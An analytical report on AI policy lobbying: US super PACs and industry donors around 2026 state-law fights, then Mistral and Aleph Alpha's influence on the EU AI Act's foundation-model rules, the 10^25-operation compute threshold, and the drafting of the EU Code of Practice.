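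Tomorrow Together is openly partisan. Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy for President Joe Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former spokesman for Senator Bernie Sanders, launched it in September. Its first campaign spent $4 million against four House Republicans who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). The ads warned of chatbots manipulating children, of job losses and of "the end of the world". Flaherty called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy". *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group then announced $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both senators lost, in a year when Democrats won most close races.

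Public First has taken the opposite approach toward Republicans. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The two strategies could conflict, because a federal law will probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and attacks on Republicans may make those votes harder to win.

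Neither of the newer groups represents an AI company. Their money is evidence of opposition from employees, unions and Democratic strategists. Only Anthropic's gifts show a frontier developer paying to support stricter rules.

### Does Anthropic want rules that burden its rivals?

Critics say Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its business. Complying with a safety law costs money, and a company that already employs safety researchers and publishes safety plans has less to change than its competitors. A high enough cost can also keep new companies out of the market. Anthropic replies that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

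The state bills Anthropic has supported mostly fit that reply. According to Rogelberg, in 2024 it gave tentative support to an amended version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed. Anthropic had first asked for changes that weakened the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which exempts most start-ups. Most of the larger developers it covers had already published safety frameworks. A law like this does little to handicap Anthropic's rivals, although it also places little burden on Anthropic.

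Amodei also argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium in 2025, when much of the industry supported it. The moratorium would have saved Anthropic compliance costs too, so his position did not obviously serve the company's short-term financial interest. He may have seen a longer-term advantage, since customers and staff who care about safety have a reason to choose a company that campaigns for it.

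The charge of self-interest is stronger on export controls and on "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Anthropic wants the government to tighten limits on both chip exports and distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic sells no chips, so companies such as Nvidia would lose the sales. Anthropic cites national security, which is a serious argument, but the limits would also benefit it commercially.

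Anthropic's position on blocking models is harder to classify. The company called for a government power to block dangerous releases three weeks after it got back the two models that the Commerce Department had made it withdraw. That call is some of the best evidence that the company will accept rules that hurt it. But its draft federal bill would have made the department persuade a court before blocking a release. Anthropic seems to want a blocking power that is harder to use than the one the government used against it.

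Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thinks Anthropic's support for state laws provoked the founding of the super PAC Leading the Future. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he told Rogelberg, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." But state legislators were writing AI bills anyway, and Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 long before the super PAC existed, so Anthropic probably played a smaller part than he suggests.

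### How Leading the Future lost donors

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. In June 2026, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which cites The New York Times. He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company. The decision did not become public until the end of September.

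Employees had criticised Brockman's first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. He said he had given in a personal capacity, but Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future, which made that claim harder to believe. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that on 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed for staff a blog post on the company's political position. The published post said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Brockman's message came ten days after the post was published.

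This timing makes staff pressure a better explanation for his withdrawal than the super PAC's poor results. He probably decided before the New York primary on 23 June, and certainly before the general election. Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. That group launched only on 18 June, so its campaigning can have had little effect on his decision. Skilled AI researchers can easily find another job, which gives them more influence over an executive than their donations would.

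The split at OpenAI went beyond the seven employees who funded Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the company's workers had aligned their political giving with Anthropic's side. The Campaign Legal Center names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the donors behind the $180 million it tallied for industry-affiliated groups.

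Ron Conway, another Leading the Future donor, also turned against it. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said in October that Conway regretted ever giving it money, according to Hashim and Irwin, citing Politico. The same month, Altman said that the AI industry's political spending had failed, according to *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026).

Leading the Future ended the 2026 election with about $20 million unspent, so the lost donations did not limit its spending. They did make it more dependent on Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, who together provided about two-thirds of its outside money. The network began as a broader coalition that also included OpenAI's president and Democratic and Republican investors. Its greater dependence on Andreessen may make its positions less flexible, because his objections to restricting AI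 go well beyond the inconvenience of differing state laws. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives".

### Calls for a slowdown and the antitrust dispute

Some leaders of frontier developers said in 2026 that slower progress would be better. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a somewhat slower pace might help society prepare, but would require coordination. Amodei said on the same panel that he would also prefer more time, but that rivalry with other countries made an enforceable agreement very difficult.

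A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, so executives who support a slowdown usually do so only if others slow down too. This condition lets them continue at full speed until everyone else agrees, whether their support is sincere or meant for good publicity.

American antitrust law is an obstacle to safety agreements between AI companies. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could violate it even if its purpose was safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In October, Gold reported that AI labs were discussing antitrust in Washington.

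On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, the subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to bring a case to trial without facts that suggest an agreement. The companies have also continued to release new models, which makes a secret slowdown hard to believe. Still, the suit gives their lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing a slowdown with one another.

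Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let the largest developers agree on prices or keep out new competitors in the name of safety, while guidance could clarify which talks are already legal.

A private agreement among AI companies to slow development could raise antitrust problems, but companies may generally lobby together for legislation, even if it restricts competition, and obey it once Congress passes it. An executive who wants a slowdown but fears a lawsuit could therefore ask Congress to require the slowdown. The SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast models gain capabilities, is a practical test of how many executives would support a mandatory slowdown.

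### What the companies have said about a ban

Support for a coordinated slowdown is poor evidence of support for a ban. A slowdown would delay developers' products but could let the leading companies keep their lead, whereas a ban would take those products away.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company refused to build something, others soon would, and that authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. He saw room for a modest slowdown if export controls first held authoritarian countries back. Anthropic later called for a power to "slow or block" dangerous releases of individual models, but did not endorse a ban.

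OpenAI's leaders took a similar view in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and Brockman wrote with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They argued that preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. They also considered an international limit on the annual growth of AI capabilities, so even then they treated a slowdown as more realistic than a ban.

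Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have no known public position on a legal ban. SpaceXAI has none either, though Musk signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He founded an AI company the same year. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. The heads of the leading American developers were not among the initial signatories. Their absence does not prove they would fight a ban, since executives decline to sign public letters for many reasons.

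If Congress seriously considered a ban, Anthropic might well side with the companies it now opposes. Public First would then have to choose between supporting the ban and keeping its largest known donor.

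## French and German lobbying on the EU's foundation-model rules in 2023

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules on foundation models from the EU's AI Act. Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had been asking the French and German governments for much the same thing. Mistral had only about 20 employees. The dispute put the whole law at risk, but the final text kept binding duties for foundation models, with fines for breaking them.

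### Parliament's text of June 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its uses. It would have banned a few uses, placed strict duties on risky ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. Models like the one behind ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the difficult details to the Commission, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Observatory is a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and much of the public evidence about this episode comes from it and its allies.

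Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further in March 2023 and proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many activities that "are not risky at all". Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings about AI that month, the busiest of the year. They reported 277 between January and mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations.

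Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The position it adopted in June instead gave foundation models their own duties in a new Article 28b. Every provider would have to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have to check its training data, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

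A Stanford University study found that most providers did not meet Article 28b's requirements at the time, and that many scored especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Digital rights campaigners still thought the article covered too little.

### The open letter from 150 companies

At the end of June, about two weeks after Parliament's vote, 150 European companies published an open letter against the foundation-model rules. They warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and of a productivity gap opening between Europe and the United States.

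According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter had three organisers: René Obermann, chair of the board of the aerospace company Airbus; Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, founder of the venture capital fund La Famiglia, which had just invested in Mistral; and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Two of the three therefore had a financial interest in one of the few European companies that Article 28b would cover, although the letter was presented as the view of European industry as a whole.

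American developers also lobbied. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states, and Meta sent a 134-page document in the four-column format the negotiators used. Three columns showed the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's wording side by side, but Meta replaced the column for the agreed text with its own suggestions.

Lobbyists' meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July 2023. By the autumn, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings about AI that year, 84 of them with industry (87%), 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) puts the corporate share of high-level meetings at 78% for 2023, perhaps because that count covers more of the year or includes different officials. Neither figure covers Mistral and Aleph Alpha's lobbying of ministers in Paris and Berlin, which turned out to matter more.

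### How small companies reached large governments

Three researchers who had worked for large American companies, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. Mensch gave that date to a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The company raised €105 million within about four weeks. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the senior Commission official responsible for digital policy.

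Cédric O advised President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019, then served as digital minister until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). Fortune (2025) lists him among Mistral's major shareholders at its launch. Social Europe reported that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations.

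France's ethics authority for public officials had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory says his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million, probably on paper, since the company was less than a year old. It also says he played an outsized role in shaping the French position, though it identifies no specific conversation that broke the lobbying ban. PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist, accused O and Mistral in the French Senate of trying to weaken the AI Act.

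Mistral also had access that did not depend on O's contacts. Macron invited representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that" the next. Mensch and O both sat on the prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI, along with people from Google, Meta and large French companies.

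In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. The company first entered Germany's lobbying register on 17 August, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), almost halfway through that six-month period. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, later obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha urged the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models.

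The two companies were valuable to their governments partly because they had so few European rivals. Ministers who wanted a European answer to ChatGPT had few other developers to ask how a rule would affect them. Mistral's argument for regulating applications rather than the underlying technology could also pass for industrial policy, whereas it sounded self-interested coming from Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had told the Commission in March that the Act should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had said the same even before it released ChatGPT.

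### The breakdown of talks and the joint paper

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, was working on a tiered compromise. By October negotiators were considering light duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for "very capable foundation models". These were models that had abilities beyond the state of the art and that people might not yet fully understand. Companies in the top tier would need a strategy for reducing risks and would face regular checks by outside experts and independent auditors. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, estimated that about ten providers would be in that tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

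In a paper dated 13 October, four days before news of the tiers became public, Microsoft asked negotiators to focus on "only the most capable category of models". Google asked them to reject the top tier, which it compared to inspecting how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the finished vehicle.

On 10 November, French, German and Italian representatives told the other negotiators that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side walked out. Four days earlier, Andrulis had announced a $500 million funding round for Aleph Alpha, so Germany seemed at the time to have a national champion worth protecting.

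France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the AI Act in the Council. Such a law normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any four states with more than 35% of the population can therefore block it, and these three have about 47%.

Germany, France and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper they circulated on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* quotes the paper's main principle, that the law "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". The paper adds that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", a passage PYMNTS also reproduced. This position is very close to what Aleph Alpha had asked for.

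The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of legal duties for foundation models. Companies would choose whether to sign up to the rules but would be bound by them once they did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would publish a model card for each foundation model, explaining how the model works and what its limits are, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the code would have no sanctions at first. The governments called the legal duties "un-tested norms". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes their code as an interim solution.

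An earlier proposal would have applied the code only to the largest providers, most of them American. In their paper, France, Germany and Italy wanted it to cover small European providers as well, because customers might trust an exempt company less. This suggests that shielding their own companies was not the governments' only aim, although a code without penalties would have placed little burden on those companies.

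### Should the law regulate uses or models?

In a statement on 16 November, which the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, Mensch argued for regulating uses. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. He compared a foundation model to the programming language C, which criminals use to write malware. The law bans the malware but not the language. O made a similar comparison before the French inquiry in 2026, pointing out that no law regulates hammers but that hitting someone with one is illegal.

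The argument has some merit. Meteorologists studying clouds and a company selling a chatbot to children could use equally powerful models, but the chatbot is much more likely to hurt someone. A rule based only on a model's power treats both uses alike. Rules on models also cost small developers proportionately more.

Companies that build products on a foundation model often can't do much about its flaws. A hospital that buys online access to a model can test its answers, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law regulates only uses, the hospital has to answer for faults that only the developer can fix. Many companies in that position are European and build on American models, so regulating only uses could have moved costs from Google and OpenAI onto the businesses that European governments wanted to help.

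Comparing models to hammers has also become less convincing as AI has improved. Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the questioning of O, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was thinking of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, but her reply applies even better to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Models can also cause harm without being part of a product that a regulator could inspect. If a model can help someone attack a computer network, criminals who steal or download it can use it without seeking approval.

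Companies can raise this objection to almost any restriction on frontier models, because mandatory testing before release, licensing and a ban on superintelligence all regulate the technology itself. A government that accepted the joint paper's principle would have to reject a ban on superintelligence, however dangerous it thought the technology was.

### What the December deal kept

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of negotiation. They rejected the joint paper's principle and kept tiers. Under the deal, all providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and providers whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, have more.

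The table compares Article 28b of Parliament's position, the governments' joint paper and the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks | Every foundation model | Only what a model card reports | Models with systemic risk |
| Test the model | Every foundation model, with independent experts as one suggested method | Only what a model card reports | Models with systemic risk, including simulated attacks; the developer may do the tests itself |
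| Document the model | Every foundation model | A model card for each | Every model, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Every foundation model | None | No separate duty, but the documentation must describe the data |
| Energy | Measure and reduce use | None | Record use in the documentation |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training material, for generative models | None | Copyright policy and public summary of training content, for every model |
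| Report serious incidents | No separate duty for foundation models | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Notify authorities of the model | Every foundation model, in an EU database | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The biggest loss from Parliament's text, shown in the first two rows, is that ordinary foundation models no longer need a risk assessment or safety tests, and even the most powerful ones do not need an outside examiner. Google and Microsoft had lobbied against independent checks, and the American government had suggested that the experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent".

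Other parts of the law became stricter. The copyright duties cover more models, the maximum fine is higher, and developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that "only a set of transparency rules remains" for most models, which is a fair description of the lower tier. Developers of the models most likely to cause large-scale harm must still test them and reduce their risks.

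The exception for open-source models helped Mistral, which had published its first model for anyone to download and modify. Parliament's text had explicitly covered such models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had publicly opposed limits on developers who share their models freely, according to TIME. But many other open-source developers had also opposed such limits, and the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk or remove the copyright duties.

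### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with decimals. Developers can argue that a model above this threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

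A common estimate of training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need:

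6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the threshold. With the same data, a model of 400 billion parameters would exceed it:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

These are roughly the sizes of two models Meta released in 2024. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The threshold did not affect Mistral when negotiators made the deal. Its first model had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach it. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 was above the threshold. But the threshold is fixed, and training runs have kept growing. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. In July 2024 Mistral released a model with 123 billion parameters, which would cross the threshold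 after about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral did not publish how many it used.

O told the French inquiry that the threshold "makes no sense" because the same computing power can serve harmless purposes. He also said that a developer above a certain level of training power must seek an authorisation. In fact, the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission and meet extra duties, but it can release the model without waiting for permission.

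Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Better methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, and compute doesn't measure what the model learned. The measure is still useful because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

### How much did the lobbying change?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" and, together with the large American companies, captured the policy-making process. The documents and meeting records it gathered with other watchdogs are good evidence that the companies had access to policymakers. Its explanation of the outcome is less certain, because the group campaigns for tighter limits on corporate lobbying and published its conclusions before Parliament had passed the Act.

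The evidence of influence is strongest for the governments' position. Aleph Alpha argued for regulating only applications, its executives met ministers repeatedly, and the German government then adopted the same principle. Polu, who took part in the French lobbying and was pleased with the result, described something similar in France and had no obvious reason to invent it.

But both governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules. In April 2023, before the 12 meetings began, Germany's economy ministry recommended that it make itself "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. A German briefing note published by FragDenStaat, a freedom-of-information site, warns that companies could become locked into American models and that German-trained researchers might move abroad. It names Aleph Alpha's Luminous as one of the country's relatively successful large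 models and calls for major investment to catch up. A minister who believed this might have opposed Article 28b without hearing from Andrulis, although Aleph Alpha's existence made catching up seem more achievable.

Italy also signed the joint paper, although it had no company as prominent in the debate as Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Habeck and his French and Italian counterparts had met industry representatives in October to discuss cooperation on AI, and he called afterwards for "innovation-friendly regulation". Italy's support suggests that a shared industrial policy could lead a government to the same position without lobbying by a national champion, but it is only one case, and Italy may have followed its two larger partners.

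Mistral's side denies that it turned against regulation for money. Mensch issued his November statement to correct what he saw as misreadings of the company's position, and said in it that he supported product safety law. O faced a more personal charge because he had said in 2022, as a minister, that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules ended up different from America's, and a year later he was organising an open letter against the Act. Under oath in May 2026, he said his positions had not changed "one iota" and that he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation.

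His answer is partly convincing. He made the 2022 remark before ChatGPT existed, when the Act dealt almost entirely with uses of AI, and he still supports strict rules on those uses. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the high-risk rules, including those protecting children, which would apply to the education company he now runs. But he also said that the provisions he objected to had appeared in September 2023, although Parliament had adopted Article 28b in June and his open letter attacked it that same month.

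The lobbying seems to have affected the law less than it affected the governments. The main retreat from Parliament's text was to reserve the heavy duties for the most powerful models. Negotiators were already discussing tiers in October, before the joint paper, so the paper can't have caused that retreat, though American companies' lobbying over the summer might have contributed. Between October and December, the clearest loss was the regular outside checks on models in the top tier. It is hard to tell whether Parliament gave them up because of the joint paper or would have traded them away anyway.

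An extreme demand can shift a compromise even when the other side rejects it. Parliament wanted an agreement before the European elections of June 2024, and France, Germany and Italy could threaten to block one. Parliament's negotiators had to use part of their bargaining power to keep binding rules for foundation models at all, which left less for making the rules strict.

Both companies said the result was acceptable. Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" with "significant improvements on the finish line". But according to DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral*, Macron voiced doubts about the Act within about a week of the December deal, which suggests that France did not get everything it wanted.

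### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, about two weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and let Mistral use its computers. For much of the previous year, Mistral had told governments that Europe needed an alternative to American technology companies.

Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its own lobbying, in breach of transparency rules. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether Microsoft and Mistral were already preparing their deal during the negotiations. People involved in the negotiations had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing what they called the "dirty work".

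Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the investment talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work", which means they overlapped with Mistral's campaign against the draft (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*). Officials who thought they were defending a European rival to Microsoft would presumably have wanted to know about the talks.

The overlap does not show that Microsoft directed anything. Mistral had its own interest in weaker rules, and it had helped organise opposition to the proposed rules by June 2023, eight months before the partnership was announced. The two companies also asked for different things. By October 2023 Microsoft was prepared to accept duties for the most capable models, while Mistral argued against regulating models at all. The final law is closer to Microsoft's position than to Mistral's. Microsoft's investment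 was also small, about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first weeks. In May 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules.

Mistral had other American connections besides Microsoft. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a long-standing critic of EU rules on AI, was an early investor. Andreessen Horowitz led a much larger funding round of €385 million, which Mistral announced within days of the December deal. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders later became the largest funders of Leading the Future. American investors therefore stood to gain from lighter European rules, whether or not Microsoft asked Mistral to lobby for them. Mensch told the French inquiry in 2026 that he would have preferred European investors but "there weren't any", and that American venture capital firms owned less than 30%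 of the company.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha since 2023

Mistral has become much larger. In May 2026 Mensch said it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round and that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was among the co-leaders. The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a public fund it backs now has a financial interest in a company it supervises. A private investment firm, EQT, manages the fund, which partly separates the Commission's roles as backer and regulator.

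Mensch also told the inquiry that five people at Mistral work on complying with regulation, including data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act. He called this manageable for a company of its size, but said it would frighten someone starting out. In 2023 five people would have been about a quarter of Mistral's staff. He added that new rules favour American companies, because they have many more lobbyists in Brussels to influence how officials apply the rules. Mistral's own lobbying success in 2023 partly contradicts this.

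Aleph Alpha did not become the competitor to OpenAI that German ministers had hoped for. In 2024 Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough to sustain a business, and the company turned to helping governments and industrial customers use AI. In July 2025 it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which Mistral had already said it would sign, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). In April 2026 it announced a plan to join forces with the Canadian company Cohere. The Schwarz Group, which owns the German supermarket chain Lidl, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the alliance as part of an effort by smaller powers to depend less on American and Chinese technology.

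Aleph Alpha still builds models. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026) reports that Kolibri has 78.1 billion parameters but uses only 3.46 billion for each token. The compute formula uses the smaller number for such models. Kolibri is almost certainly far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because reaching it would have required about 480 trillion training tokens.

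## Lobbying over how the EU AI Act is applied

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but it leaves many practical questions open. For example, it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks without settling which risks they must test for or how thoroughly. Officials, outside experts and standards bodies decide these details later, and most of the Act's duties were due to start between one and three years after it became law. Companies that failed to keep a duty out of the Act could therefore still try to narrow or delay it.

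Technical standards matter most for the Act's high-risk rules, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and medical devices. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. These standards are written by private bodies, together called CEN-CENELEC. They have traditionally dealt with subjects such as machine safety and chemicals in toys, and the AI Act is the first law to use their standards for fundamental rights, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Civil society groups make up only 9% of the committee on AI, by the Observatory's count. A standards body needs engineers who know the products, and most of them work for companies, but some decisions, such as how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, are not purely about engineering.

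### Who wrote the Code of Practice

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, ran the process.

More than 1,000 people and organisations asked to take part, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Model providers also got dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Nearly half of the reported invitees were American companies, 15 in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also on the list.

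The other 350 or so organisations had much less contact with the chairs. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Sources told the two watchdogs that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the providers' workshops but never did. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

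The Commission did not answer the watchdogs' questions before they published. When it released the final Code on 10 July 2025, it described the text as the work of 13 independent experts with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society groups and academics. This does not contradict the watchdogs' findings, which concern how closely the experts listened to each group rather than how many people they heard from. Google saw the opposite imbalance, complaining to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

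The case for separate workshops was reasonable, because the experts needed to know whether developers could carry out a proposed test, and the voluntary code needed companies to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. But the need for signatures also gave companies bargaining power that no other participant had. One civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

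The watchdogs also objected to the three consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award. Accenture, a partner of several large American developers, owned Intellera. The Centre for European Policy Studies' paying corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. The watchdogs took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

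Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. A biased summary could have affected what the experts read, but the watchdogs do not identify any passage of the Code that changed as a result. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the watchdogs consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

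### What changed between the drafts

The second draft divided risks into two groups. Providers had to look for and reduce systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but had much weaker duties for a list of additional risks. Google and Microsoft then asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the list of additional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies used identical wording for the request in their confidential lobbying papers. The drafters made the change in the third draft, so providers would have to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

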